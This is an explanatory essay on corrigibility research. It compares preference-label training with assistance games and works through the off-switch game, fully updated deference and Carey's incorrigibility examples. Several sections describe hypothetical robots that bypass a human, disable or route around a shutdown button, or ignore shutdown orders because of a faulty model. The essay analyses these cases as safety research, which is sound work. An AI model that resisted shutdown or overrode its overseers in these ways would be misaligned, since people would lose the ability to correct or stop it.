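# Can preference labels teach an AI to ask and be cautious? Reward models compared with objectives that produce the behaviour

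## What is being compared, and where the question came from

Developers can rarely write down what people want as a formula, so they have AI systems learn it from people. The first of two broad approaches is to collect human judgements of which behaviour is better and train the system to behave in ways that people judge well. The second is to have the system serve a goal that only the user knows, which it must work out from her words and actions. Advocates of the second approach claim it has an advantage when a request is unclear.

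Suppose a user asks an AI assistant with access to her files to clear the old material out of a project folder. "Old" might mean superseded drafts, or everything from last year's project, including signed contracts. The assistant cannot see her *intent*, meaning which of these she wants. It can guess and delete the files she most likely means, ask her, or hold back by moving the doubtful files to an archive and deleting nothing. A wrong guess may destroy a contract, a question takes up her time, and archiving the files leaves the job half done. A competent human assistant chooses based on how unsure they are and how bad a mistake would be. *Caution* here means choosing a reversible option, not acting, or seeking permission when an action might be badly wrong. The dispute is about whether an AI system will ask and be cautious because of its objective, or only because somebody taught it to.

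### Learning a score from comparisons

The first way starts from the *preference label*, which is a human's statement that one of two behaviours or responses is better than the other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a version for video games and simulated robots, with three parts that run at the same time. An agent acts in its environment, and its actions are recorded. A person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. A neural network called the *reward model* learns from these labels to predict the person's choices, giving preferred behaviour a higher score.

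The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, ties the scores to the choices. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of behaviours a and b, then

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. If a leads by 1, people should choose it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by 3, about 95%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score would leave these probabilities the same. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, using the gap between two players' ratings to predict who wins. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

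After that, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries things out and shifts towards whatever earned more reward. Here the agent learns to collect as much predicted reward as possible. Training a system in this way to score highly on a reward model is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. For a language model, two responses to the same prompt take the place of the clips.

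The method was attractive because it needed little human feedback, which Christiano and colleagues gave on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. On simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 labels nearly matched training on the true reward. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour with no obvious reward formula.

The training procedure selects questions to put to people, which is different from the agent itself learning to ask. The researchers fitted several reward models to different samples of the labels and sent people the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it made results worse. Ideally, they wrote, one would choose queries by their *value of information*, the expected gain from deciding after an answer arrives instead of before it. The agent turning backflips receives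 the average of the models' scores, which doesn't show their disagreement, and it has no action for consulting anyone. An assistant trained this way would ask about the contracts only if asking had itself come to score well.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) uses people's behaviour rather than their judgements. It infers the reward function that would explain the observed behaviour, assuming that behaviour was optimal or close to it. A common looser assumption is that the probability of a person taking an action grows exponentially with the action's value, which makes good choices likely but still allows for mistakes. In the classical setup, the robot first infers a reward function and then maximises it.

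*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that only she knows. She can make two items, and she makes two staples. Suppose she would do that whenever θ is below one third, and that the robot initially considered every value of θ equally likely. After seeing her choice, it considers every value between 0 and one third equally likely. The robot then acts alone, and can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. The paper proves that the robot does best by acting as though θ were the mean of its belief, which here is one sixth. At that value, 90 staples are worth 75 points, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15, so the robot makes staples.

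Now suppose she had made one of each, as she does when θ lies between one third and two thirds. The robot's mean estimate of θ is then one half, and it makes 50 of each for a score of 50. If θ is really 0.35, ninety staples would have earned 58.5. The robot's belief allows for this, and a single question could have settled it, but the human has already left the game. Since no further evidence can arrive, the robot's uncertainty affects its actions only through the mean. Some IRL methods discard even the uncertainty by picking one reward function from the many that fit. In either case, running classical IRL and then optimising the single resulting reward produces an agent with no reason to ask questions.

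### Sharing a reward that only one player knows

An *assistance game* keeps the human in play. It is a game in which a human and an assistant share one reward function that only the human knows at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues named it *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, or CIRL. The ingredients are a set of states of the world, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how actions change the state, a set of possible values for the hidden parameter θ, and a prior probability over them that both players know. Chance draws θ and shows it to the human alone. At every step both players act, each sees what the other did, and both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the human's action a_H, the assistant's action a_R and the true θ. The pair's aim is to maximise the expected total

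J = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) · R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ) ]

where t counts the steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

The assistant's fixed objective is for the human to do well by her own reward function, and it gets better at this as it learns what that function is. It does not adopt her desires as its own. A robot that watches someone in the morning may infer that she wants coffee, but it should not come to want coffee for itself.

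In an assistance game, asking a question is one of the assistant's possible actions. It slightly reduces the immediate reward, but is worthwhile when the answer would change what the assistant does next by enough to matter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that the shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although the objective includes no explicit term for either. In this sense, asking and caution are said to come "on their own". This claim is about assistance games, also called cooperative IRL (CIRL). Classical IRL does not support it, though the similar names make it easy to assume that the two share the same properties.

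The claim also depends on a *human model*, the assistant's assumption about how a person with a given intent speaks and acts. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows formally that what the assistant should conclude from one human action depends on the human's whole policy, including what she would have done under other goals. Suppose the assistant announces that it will delete last year's files in ten minutes and gets no reply. Silence is close to consent if the user reads every message, but it is no evidence of consent if she is at lunch. An assistant with the wrong human model can therefore follow the objective faithfully and still delete files the user wanted to keep.

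### How the simpler method became the standard one

In 2014, before the idea had its current name, Fern and colleagues described an assistant that helps someone whose goal is hidden from it, but they treated the person as part of the environment. The 2016 CIRL paper modelled the person as a player with her own reasons to be informative. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues presented their method as a specific instance of CIRL in which the human can interact only by stating preferences. That classification is fair, but it leaves out most of what made the game interesting, because a person who can only choose between clips cannot explain what she wants.

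*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), written mostly by DeepMind researchers, set out a research agenda for reward modelling. It divides the problem into learning what to achieve, which is done by the reward model, and learning how to achieve it, which is done by reinforcement learning. The agenda assumes that a system can learn users' intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour.

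They count IRL as one form of reward modelling, with behaviour as the feedback, and find two shortcomings in it. First, behaviour alone does not determine the reward. A reward of zero everywhere, for instance, is consistent with anything a person does, because it makes every action equally good. Second, IRL assumes that people pursue their reward directly, even when this is a poor way to communicate it. It is much easier to tell a robot to make coffee every morning at eight than to make one's own coffee at eight for several days while it watches.

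CIRL answers the second complaint, but Leike and colleagues object that it requires specifying a prior over reward functions instead of a reward function, and that its optimal solution requires prescribing how the user will behave, which nobody can do. They add that a user who really could observe her own reward function could just give it to the agent. The force of this last point seems to depend on how large the hidden goal is. Nobody can list all her values, but the user with the messy folder knows which files she meant and just hasn't said so, and much of the everyday case for clarifying questions concerns goals as small as hers. The agenda did keep CIRL's ideas that agents should optimise a reward they cannot directly see, and that finding efficient ways for users to communicate their intentions is a central difficulty.

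Assistance games are harder to build than RLHF, which helps explain why RLHF had become the default for language models by 2022. As a student, Lawrence Chan worked on an assistance game in which the human is still learning what she likes. The main result was that a robot that ignores this learning may prevent her from ever discovering her preferences. In his 2026 retrospective, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan still thinks the core idea is good. But he finds it far from obvious how to build such modelling into actual algorithms, and concedes that his own paper avoided the problem by handing the game to a general-purpose optimiser. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) names two obstacles for assistance games in general. Planning while unsure of the reward is computationally intractable in the general case, and the assistant needs a human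 model good enough to predict how real people respond to it. Earlier studies had used fewer than 20 possible goals. RLHF needs only labels, a network to fit to them and a standard learning algorithm, with no human acting alongside the system and no explicit account of what she might want.

Research on assistance games continues. Laidlaw and colleagues studied a building game with more than 10^400 possible goals. In 2026, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues published *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, which gives what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that the two players repeat many times. Stuart Russell is an author of both papers and of the 2016 paper, so a fair amount of the case for assistance games comes from one circle of researchers.

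### Three questions that come apart

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF does not encourage a model to stay uncertain about a user's goals, and that an objective of producing highly rated single responses discourages clarifying questions and hedged answers. Whether they are right depends on which of three questions we are asking.

Whether labels can convey the behaviour at all depends on what a reward model can represent and what it can learn from comparisons. Leike and colleagues argue that a suitable reward function exists. It rewards the agent only when its history is one in which it behaves as it should, so any optimal policy will behave that way. These histories can include ones in which the agent asked about the contracts before deleting. However, the existence of such a function does not show that anyone's labels would lead to it.

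Ordinary preference labels may not teach an AI to ask and be cautious. An annotator who compares two replies to the folder request may not know what the user meant, and may never see what happened to the files. If neither reply contains a question, her label gives no direct information about asking. If ordinary labels fall short, an alternative is *explicit transfer*, which means teaching the behaviour directly through demonstrations, labels aimed at it, or written rules.

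*Does the behaviour generalise to new cases?* An assistant may learn to ask before deleting files and still send a large payment on a vague instruction. An agent that optimised for a goal it was unsure of, using a sound model of the human, would ask in both cases whenever the stakes and its doubt warranted it. A neural network trained on an assistance game may not do this, because it too learns from examples. Many different internal procedures would produce the same behaviour on those examples, and only some of them keep track of what the user might want.

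## Why an agent that is unsure of the goal asks, waits and accepts correction

In the simplest case, the assistant can calculate whether a question is worth asking. In the messy folder example, the user wants to remove either only the superseded drafts (intent A) or everything from last year (intent B). The assistant gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4. Doing what she wanted earns 10 points, doing the other thing loses 5, and asking loses 1 because it interrupts her. The points measure how good the result is for her, since the assistant's only aim is for her to do well.

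If the assistant acts on A without asking, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 points. If it acts on B, it can expect only 1. If it asks and she answers truthfully, it does the right thing in either case and ends up with 10 − 1 = 9 points, so it asks. The value of information of her answer is 10 − 4 = 6 points, which is more than the 1 point it loses by asking.

As the assistant grows surer of what the user wants, it gains less by asking. With a probability p on A, acting on A is worth 15p − 5 points, which exceeds the 9 points for asking when p is above 14/15, or about 93%. If asking took off 3 points, perhaps because the user is in a meeting, the assistant would stop asking at 80%. It doesn't have to be taught to ask less when she is busy, but it does need to know how many points to subtract for interrupting her.

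Now let a wrong deletion cost 20 points instead of 5, as it might if the contracts had no backup.

| What the assistant does | Expected points if a wrong act costs 5 | Expected points if a wrong act costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on A | 4 | −2 |
| Acts on B | 1 | −8 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Asks, then acts | 9 | 9 |

Asking is still best if the user can answer. If the user is on a plane and can't, the assistant does better to leave the files alone, and it should act on A only once p exceeds two thirds. If moving the doubtful files to an archive were worth 3 points under either intent, it would do that instead. The same calculation leads the assistant to ask and to be cautious, so it needs no separate instruction to be careful.

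Written as a formula, the value of information is

VOI = E[ max over a of E(U | a, answer) ] − max over a of E(U | a)

where U is the user's payoff and a is the assistant's action. This can't be negative, because the assistant is free to ignore the answer. It is zero if the assistant would do the same thing whatever she said, which is why an agent of this kind would not pester her about details that make no difference.

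The formula also depends on how often the assistant expects her answers to be correct. Suppose that probability is q, because she may misread the question or forget what is in the folder. In the original example, following her answer is worth 15q − 5 before the cost of asking, so asking beats acting on A only if q is above two thirds. An assistant that wrongly thinks its user is careless will delete files when it should have asked.

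### From one decision to a game

A real task involves many decisions, and the user may reveal something at each step. To handle this, a designer can fix the human model in advance as π_H(a_H | s, θ), the probability that a person with the hidden parameter θ takes action a_H in state s. The person then becomes part of the assistant's environment, and their actions carry information about θ. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) describes assistance games in this way.

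What remains is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, which is a decision problem for one agent that cannot see everything that matters. Here it cannot see θ. It keeps a belief b(θ), meaning a probability for each possible value, and after each human action it applies Bayes' rule:

new b(θ) is proportional to old b(θ) × π_H(a_H | s, θ)

Suppose the user remarks that last year's files are cluttering up the folder. The assistant's human model gives that remark a probability of 0.2 under intent A and 0.7 under intent B. Multiplying these by the prior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.12 and 0.28, so the probability of A falls to 0.3 and that of B rises to 0.7. Acting on B is now worth 5.5 points in the original example, which is more than before but still less than the 9 for asking.

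The best policy then satisfies

V(s, b) = max over a_R of { expected reward now + γ · E[ V(next s, next b) ] }

A question lowers the first term a little and can raise the second a lot, because the robot's next belief will be more precise. In the equation, a question is an action like any other. A robot might learn as much by starting slowly and seeing whether anyone objects.

In the paper that introduced CIRL, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a related result without fixing the human's behaviour. They imagine a coordinator who sees what both players see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to each possible θ. Every assistance game is equivalent to a single-agent POMDP with this coordinator as the agent, and the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ.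 It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief.

This makes the problem exponentially easier than coordinating two agents in general, but it is still hard. With 3 human actions and 10 possible values of θ, the coordinator has 3^10, or 59,049, rules to choose from for the human alone. The optimal pair also shows what the two could achieve if they agreed on a convention before the human learned θ. Real users have no such agreement, and the paper acknowledges that computing the optimal pair is different from solving the game in practice.

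Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that expert behaviour, meaning what the human would do alone, is in general not the best way to teach, even when the learner expects an expert. In their office-supply example, suppose θ is 0.49, so a paperclip is worth 0.49 points to the human and a staple 0.51. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 points, rather than one of each, worth 1. But if the robot sees her make two staples, it will make 90 more, worth 45.9 points to her. If it sees one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 points on her own items and gains her about 4 on the robot's. At the optimum she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas someone who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly one half.

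They also simulated the effect on a grid where a robot learns from a demonstrated route. For 500 random reward functions, they compared a demonstrator that went to the best spot and stayed there with one that chose its route to be informative. The informative demonstrator left the robot with a better estimate of the reward function on all three of their measures. Both demonstrators were algorithms, so this is not evidence that people teach this way.

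The proof gives less support for asking questions. The paper's abstract lists active learning by the robot among the behaviours that optimal solutions produce, but none of its three theorems states when a robot will ask a question. The robot in the office-supply game has no way to ask one. The argument that a robot will ask depends on the value of information, and it requires the designer to have given the robot questions it can ask and someone who will answer them.

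### When nothing more can be learned

Once the human had left the game, the office-supply robot acted on the mean of its belief. Every expected-reward maximiser that can learn nothing more acts on an average in this way, and the proof takes a few lines. Let the assistant follow some plan. Since no evidence about θ will reach it, its actions cannot depend on θ, and neither can the states it passes through. The plan therefore leads to each sequence of states and actions with the same probability whatever θ is. The expected reward at step t is an average over these sequences and over θ, and the assistant can do the averaging over θ first:

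E[ Σ γ^t · R(s_t, a_t; θ) ] = E[ Σ γ^t · R̄(s_t, a_t) ], where R̄(s, a) = Σ b(θ) · R(s, a; θ)

Every plan gets the same score as it would if the average reward, R̄, were known to be the true reward. The best plan for the unsure agent is therefore also the best plan for an agent that is certain of R̄, so the two behave identically.

Doubt about the goal gives an agent reason to ask or wait when it might learn something by doing so, but it does not make the agent averse to gambles. Suppose one action gains 100 points under one intent and loses 90 under another, with equal odds, and a second action gains 4 points for sure. The first is worth 5 on average, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes it. In the folder example with the large penalty for a mistake, the assistant did nothing because acting was worth −2 on average, and an agent certain of losing 2 points would also have done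 nothing. A designer who wants an agent to avoid gambles has to add that separately, for instance by scoring each plan on its worst plausible outcome, as "Inverse Reward Design" does.

### The off switch

A person who can switch a robot off is also a source of information for it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a minimal model of a robot deciding whether to leave its off switch working. The paper addresses the problem that a robot with almost any fixed goal has a reason to stay on, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off.

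The robot moves first and has three options. It can act without consulting the human, which gives her a payoff of U. It can switch itself off, which gives her 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. Only the human knows U. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same set-up by having Nature draw U from a probability distribution before play begins.

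Let the action be deleting the drafts, worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 4. If the robot waits and the human is rational, she allows the deletion when it is worth 10 and stops it when it is worth −5, so waiting is worth 6. In general a rational human turns U into the larger of U and 0:

- waiting minus acting at once = E[max(−U, 0)], the losses she would prevent
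- waiting minus switching off = E[max(U, 0)], the gains she would let through

Neither quantity can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. The robot's incentive to wait is the smaller of the two, here 2 points, and it is greater than zero whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The switch is valuable to the robot for the same reason that an answer is.

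The robot gains from waiting because her decision depends on U. If lightning were as likely to hit the switch when the deletion was good as when it was bad, waiting would give the robot some mixture of U and 0, which could never be worth more than the better of acting and switching off. Earlier work by Soares and colleagues tried to repair an agent's utility function from outside, and at best made a robot indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. The robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' work has a positive incentive to leave the switch working, because it treats a press of the switch as evidence that it was wrong.

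The result weakens when the human makes mistakes. The paper models her as *noisily rational*, allowing the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β measures how erratic she is. At β = 5 she allows a deletion worth 10 about 88% of the time and one worth −5 about 27% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 4.7 points, still more than the 4 for acting. At β = 10 it is worth about 3.6, and the robot bypasses her. It does so for her benefit, by its own lights, because it expects her to stop too many good deletions.

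For a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the paper derives the whole trade-off:

incentive to wait = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, so the first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well the human's decisions match what is good for her. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess, and the second term is the utility that would be lost if those overrulings were random. A robot that is certain of U has σ² = 0 and will wait only for a human who never errs. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The goal is clear and the passenger's judgement is poor, so a big red off button would be irresponsible.

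In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted, which suggests that designers should not make robots as uncertain as possible. Beyond that point, more uncertainty made the robot defer more but reduced its usefulness. This loss grew steeply as the robot had more actions to choose from, because it could no longer tell which of them to propose.

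### Fully updated deference

AI safety researchers call a system *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which takes this definition from Soares and colleagues, also requires that the system not work against its operators to prevent a shutdown they have already prepared for. In the off-switch game, uncertainty about the goal seems to be enough to make an agent corrigible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that the uncertainty runs out, an argument known as the "problem of fully updated deference".

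An agent that is unsure of the reward gathers information until there is nothing more it can learn. By the average-reward result, it then behaves as if its average were a known objective, which gives it the usual reasons to disable its off switch. In the off-switch game, the robot also has less reason to defer as it becomes more certain. When it was 60% sure that the deletion was worth 10, waiting for the human with β = 5 was better than acting at once. If it becomes 95% sure, acting at once is worth 9.25 and waiting is worth only 8.3.

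Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley group that Stuart Russell founded, discussed the objection in his newsletter review of Russell's book *Human Compatible*. He accepts the reasoning but thinks it is a problem only if the agent's belief is wrong. An agent that started from a sensible belief and has learned everything it can should know that people like to be happy and don't like to be killed, so optimising the average should lead to good outcomes. A patient agent would also have reason to learn a great deal before it settled. If its choices will matter for ten thousand days, spending one more day on questions uses about one ten-thousandth of the total time, which is worthwhile if the answer has a better than one in ten thousand chance of doubling the value of the remaining days.

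Shah raises a different objection, that the off-switch game ends as soon as the human decides. In a longer game, a robot confident that some action, such as doing nothing, was harmless might disable its switch, do nothing, and watch the human until it had worked out why she wanted it off. Shah doesn't think this outcome is obviously bad, because the robot would do nothing until it knew how to help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their game, where the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. The robot in the theorem therefore leaves its switch alone partly because it has no other way to learn.

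### Obedience and missing features

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines whether a well-informed robot ought to obey at all. In the paper's model, the human gives an order at each step and the robot decides whether to follow it. The human chooses orders by a fixed, noisily rational policy, and the robot tries to infer her values from them.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. When she is not, a robot that acts on its average estimate of her preferences can do better than one that simply obeys, because it draws on all her past orders and a single bad one has less effect. A robot that always obeys does only as well as her orders, so any gain must come from disobeying. In the long run, the best robot follows her order only when it is the right one. On this analysis,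 a good assistant should show the fading deference that worries Yudkowsky, provided that its model of her is right.

Milli and colleagues then tested robots whose models had the wrong features. Their simulations used ten actions and ten *features*, the measurable properties of an action that the human might care about. When the robot's model left out some of these features, the robot was less obedient than it should have been, and in some cases did worse than a robot that followed orders blindly. When the model included extra, irrelevant features, the robot was more obedient than it needed to be but still did well in the end. For example, an assistant that thinks its user cares about the age and size of files, but doesn't consider their legal standing, will struggle to explain an order to keep a large old contract and may well treat the order as a mistake.

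In the worst case, repeating an order never makes the robot comply. Suppose a thermostat robot's model allows only for people who want the room as warm as possible and people who want it as cool as possible. If someone orders the middle setting, the robot will never comply, because no goal it can represent makes that the best order. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the general consequence of an incomplete model as persistent misalignment, in which the robot goes on choosing worse actions with some positive probability indefinitely, however many orders it sees.

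Milli and colleagues propose two precautions. The first is for the robot to use a cruder estimate, choosing the preferences that make the human's orders most probable and ignoring its own prior. This robot is at least as likely to obey a first order as any other robot that acts on an estimate of her preferences. Unlike the theoretically optimal robot, it also makes the same choices even if it has misjudged how erratic she is. The second precaution is a trial period in which the robot obeys for, say, ten rounds and checks how often its own estimate would have led it to follow a first order. If the estimate would not have done so nearly every time, the robot's model is probably missing something, and it carries on obeying. In their simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and no worse when none were.

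### A wrong sign and a shutdown button

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines what happens when the code contains an error. Yudkowsky's institute supported his work, and his examples are small enough to check by hand.

The robot can take a risky action worth 2 − 52θ to the human, or a safe one worth 1. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. When θ is 1, the risky action loses her 50 points. In nine cases out of ten the robot has the right formula. In the tenth, a programmer's sign error has changed it to 2 + 52θ. By that formula the risky action is worth 2 or 54 and always beats the safe one, so nothing the human does to convey θ can change the robot's choice. The robot is unsure about θ, as it should be according to the theory, but it is certain about the formula. The human therefore loses 50 points in 5% of games, which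 contributes −2.5 to the average. Even if every other game goes perfectly, the average is about −1.05.

Carey next adds a state in which the human can order a shutdown worth 0. This makes no difference, because the faulty robot values carrying on at 2 or more and ignores the order. If he instead hard-codes the robot to obey shutdown orders, the human can ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if she sees the robot heading for the risky one, which raises the average to 0.9.

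But a robot that can plan will look for a route that avoids the button. A large reward for shutting down makes even the healthy robot shut itself down. A reward exactly equal to what the robot would have expected to get by carrying on works if avoiding the button has some disadvantage for the robot. It fails if avoiding the button brings even a trivial benefit, as it might if the button's parts had some other use.

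He also has a counterexample to the trial period. Suppose the robot can't tell two actions apart, and always performs the worse one when it means to do either. It will predict the human's orders perfectly and pass the trial. If the better action is shutting down, it will then permanently ignore shutdown orders.

*Human Compatible*, as Shah reports it, replies that an agent should never give any hypothesis a probability of zero. The agent could start with simple hypotheses about the reward and add more as these fail to explain what people do. This would work in Carey's game. Suppose the faulty robot gives a 1% probability to the sign being reversed, and believes that the human chooses at random one time in a hundred. A shutdown order would be a rare slip if the faulty formula were right, but the expected choice if the sign were reversed and θ were 1. A single shutdown order therefore raises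 the probability of a reversed sign to about one half. The robot then estimates that carrying on is worth about −11, so it stops.

The difficulty is getting the right hypothesis onto the list. Carey points out that the agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, that exact reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable, and that the shortcuts programmers would use instead can contain errors. Shah thinks the expanding list could work in principle but also doubts that it is computationally feasible. He adds that Carey's and Yudkowsky's objections are worrying only if nobody can write down even a reasonable prior over rewards, which he calls quite a strong claim.

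Shah and Carey are partly addressing different questions. Shah asks whether an agent built this way would usually behave well, while Carey asks what a shutdown button is for. Carey seems clearly right about the button. People install one in case everything else fails, and a button that works only if the robot's prior is sound gives little protection then. Carey would prefer a small module, simple enough to verify, that overrides the rest of the system and that the system has no incentive to remove. He thinks this could fit within the CIRL framework, so his proposal adds to the approach, but acceptance of correction would no longer come entirely from the objective.

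### Errors in the human model

Carey's robot has the wrong formula for the reward, but a robot can also go wrong by misreading people, even when its list of possible goals is sound. For example, it can miss what a request implies about the speaker's beliefs. Someone who sends a robot out for coffee presumably thinks there is reasonably priced coffee nearby. If there isn't, Shah writes in his summary of the book, the robot should come back and ask rather than travel hundreds of miles to get it.

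*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives a small example of how much the reading matters. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each will add one more, starting with the person. Shape X needs both new blocks at the side. Shape Y needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

A robot that uses standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if she were alone. On that assumption, someone who wants X must place her block at the side, and someone who wants Y does so half the time. If the robot's initial probability for X is b, then after seeing a block at the side its probability for X is 2b/(1 + b). For b = 0.3 this is 0.46, which is less than one half, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes Y. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot is sure that she wants Y and completes it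 by adding a block at the side. A person who wants X therefore cannot get it, even though the robot gave X a 30% probability at the start and reasoned correctly from its assumptions. The same happens for any b below one third.

The paper's remedy is a robot that assumes the person chooses her move with the robot in mind. Someone who wanted Y could make that clear by placing her first block on top. A block at the side therefore signals X, and the robot completes X however unlikely it thought X was at the start. The paper proves that, when the person is close to perfectly rational, this reasoning gives the best possible result in games where each goal has a distinctive signal that she can give without any loss.

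Milli recommended the opposite. She proved that in games where the two players share a payoff, assuming a literal human is more robust than assuming one who is trying to teach, and her experiments with human data suggested the same. Hadfield-Menell likewise found that strategies that treat human actions as a code can be optimal when both sides use the same code, but arbitrarily bad when they don't.

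The block game shows how both sides can be right. If b is again 0.3 and the person pays no attention to the robot, the literal robot fails her whenever she wants X, which is 30% of the time. The signal-reading robot fails her when she wants Y but starts at the side, which is 35% of the time, so it does slightly worse on average. But she can avoid all of its errors by learning to start on top, whereas she can't prevent the literal robot's. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* defends its robot on similar grounds, as more responsive to what people do even if its assumptions about them are wrong. That argument is good for a person who uses the assistant every day but poor for a stranger who uses it once.

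Shah thinks a model relating people's preferences to their behaviour sounds extremely hard to get completely right. He finds it plausible that people could correct mistakes as they come up, since an agent that is unsure of its reward will let them shut it down, but he is not confident this is enough. Carey's games give a reason for doubt, because the agent's willingness to accept a correction depends on the same model that needs correcting.

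### What training would have to produce

Everything so far assumes an agent that actually holds a belief over goals, updates it by Bayes' rule and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Shah separately objects that nobody may ever build such an agent directly. He can imagine powerful AI arising from learning alone, and thinks the same idea underlies the research agendas of OpenAI and DeepMind. A system produced this way raises the problem of *inner alignment*, which is whether it pursues the objective its designers trained it on.

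Training a network on an assistance game, even a perfectly specified one, does not determine which procedure the network learns. One network might track what the user could want and weigh how bad a mistake would be, while another might learn to ask whenever a request contains a vague word like "old". If asking happened to be the right response to every vague request in training, both would score the same.

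The agent in the worked example and a network with the habit of asking would behave differently when the numbers changed. The agent stops asking once it is 93% sure, or 80% sure if the user is busy, and is more willing to ask when a mistake would do more harm. The network would keep asking about "old" files after the user had explained what she meant, and would delete contracts that had no backup without asking if the request was clearly worded.

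## What preference labels can teach about asking

In the folder example, the user wants to remove either only the superseded drafts (intent A, probability 0.6) or everything from last year (intent B, probability 0.4). Asking is worth 9 points and the better guess is worth 4. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to learn this from preference labels. Raters see the request and three possible replies: deleting the drafts ("guess A"), deleting everything from last year ("guess B"), and asking which the user meant. Each rater treats the request as her own and knows what she would have meant. Six in ten have intent A, and four in ten have intent B.

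A rater with intent A ranks guess A first because it finishes her job, then the question, which delays her, and then guess B, which destroys files she needs. A rater with intent B ranks them in the reverse order. The labels therefore come out like this:

| Comparison | Share of raters who prefer the first |
|---|---|
| Guess A or the question | 60% |
| Guess A or guess B | 60% |
| The question or guess B | 60% |

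If raters compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores for these labels are about 0.27 for guess A, 0 for the question and −0.27 for guess B. Reinforcement learning on those scores trains the assistant to delete the drafts without asking. More labels would not help. No rater has made a mistake, since for someone with intent A, guess A is worth 10 points and the question only 9.

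The problem arises because raters know something the assistant will not. A rater who imagined the request coming from a stranger and worked out the average value of each reply would choose the question, which averages 9 points against 4. If every rater did this, ordinary labels would teach the assistant to ask. But a rater who assumes "old material" means drafts, without noticing that it could mean anything else, gives the same labels as someone with intent A.

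### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the general result behind this example. It uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. Hidden context here includes the rater's intent, her random mistakes, and her identity when a developer pools labels from many people.

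Their theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give each option any score. Under these conditions, standard preference learning ranks the options by *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that an option wins against the others. Guess A wins 60% of its comparisons with each alternative, so its Borda count is 0.6. The question wins 40% against guess A and 60% against guess B, which averages to 0.5. Guess B wins 40% against each alternative, so its count is 0.4.

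The reason is fairly simple. When the Bradley–Terry scores fit as well as they can, the number of wins they predict for each option equals the number it actually had:

Σ over b of 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))) = Σ over b of P(a preferred to b)

An option with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of beating each opponent, so its total on the left is higher. Its total on the right must then be higher too, and that total determines its Borda count.

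Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count loses the size of a preference, because it replaces each option's value to a rater with its rank among the options and then averages the ranks. A rater with intent A values the right guess at 10, the question at 9 and the wrong guess at −5, which become first, second and third place. The 1-point gap between the right guess and the question then counts as much as the 14-point gap between the question and the wrong guess, even though whether the question is worth asking depends on the sizes of those gaps.

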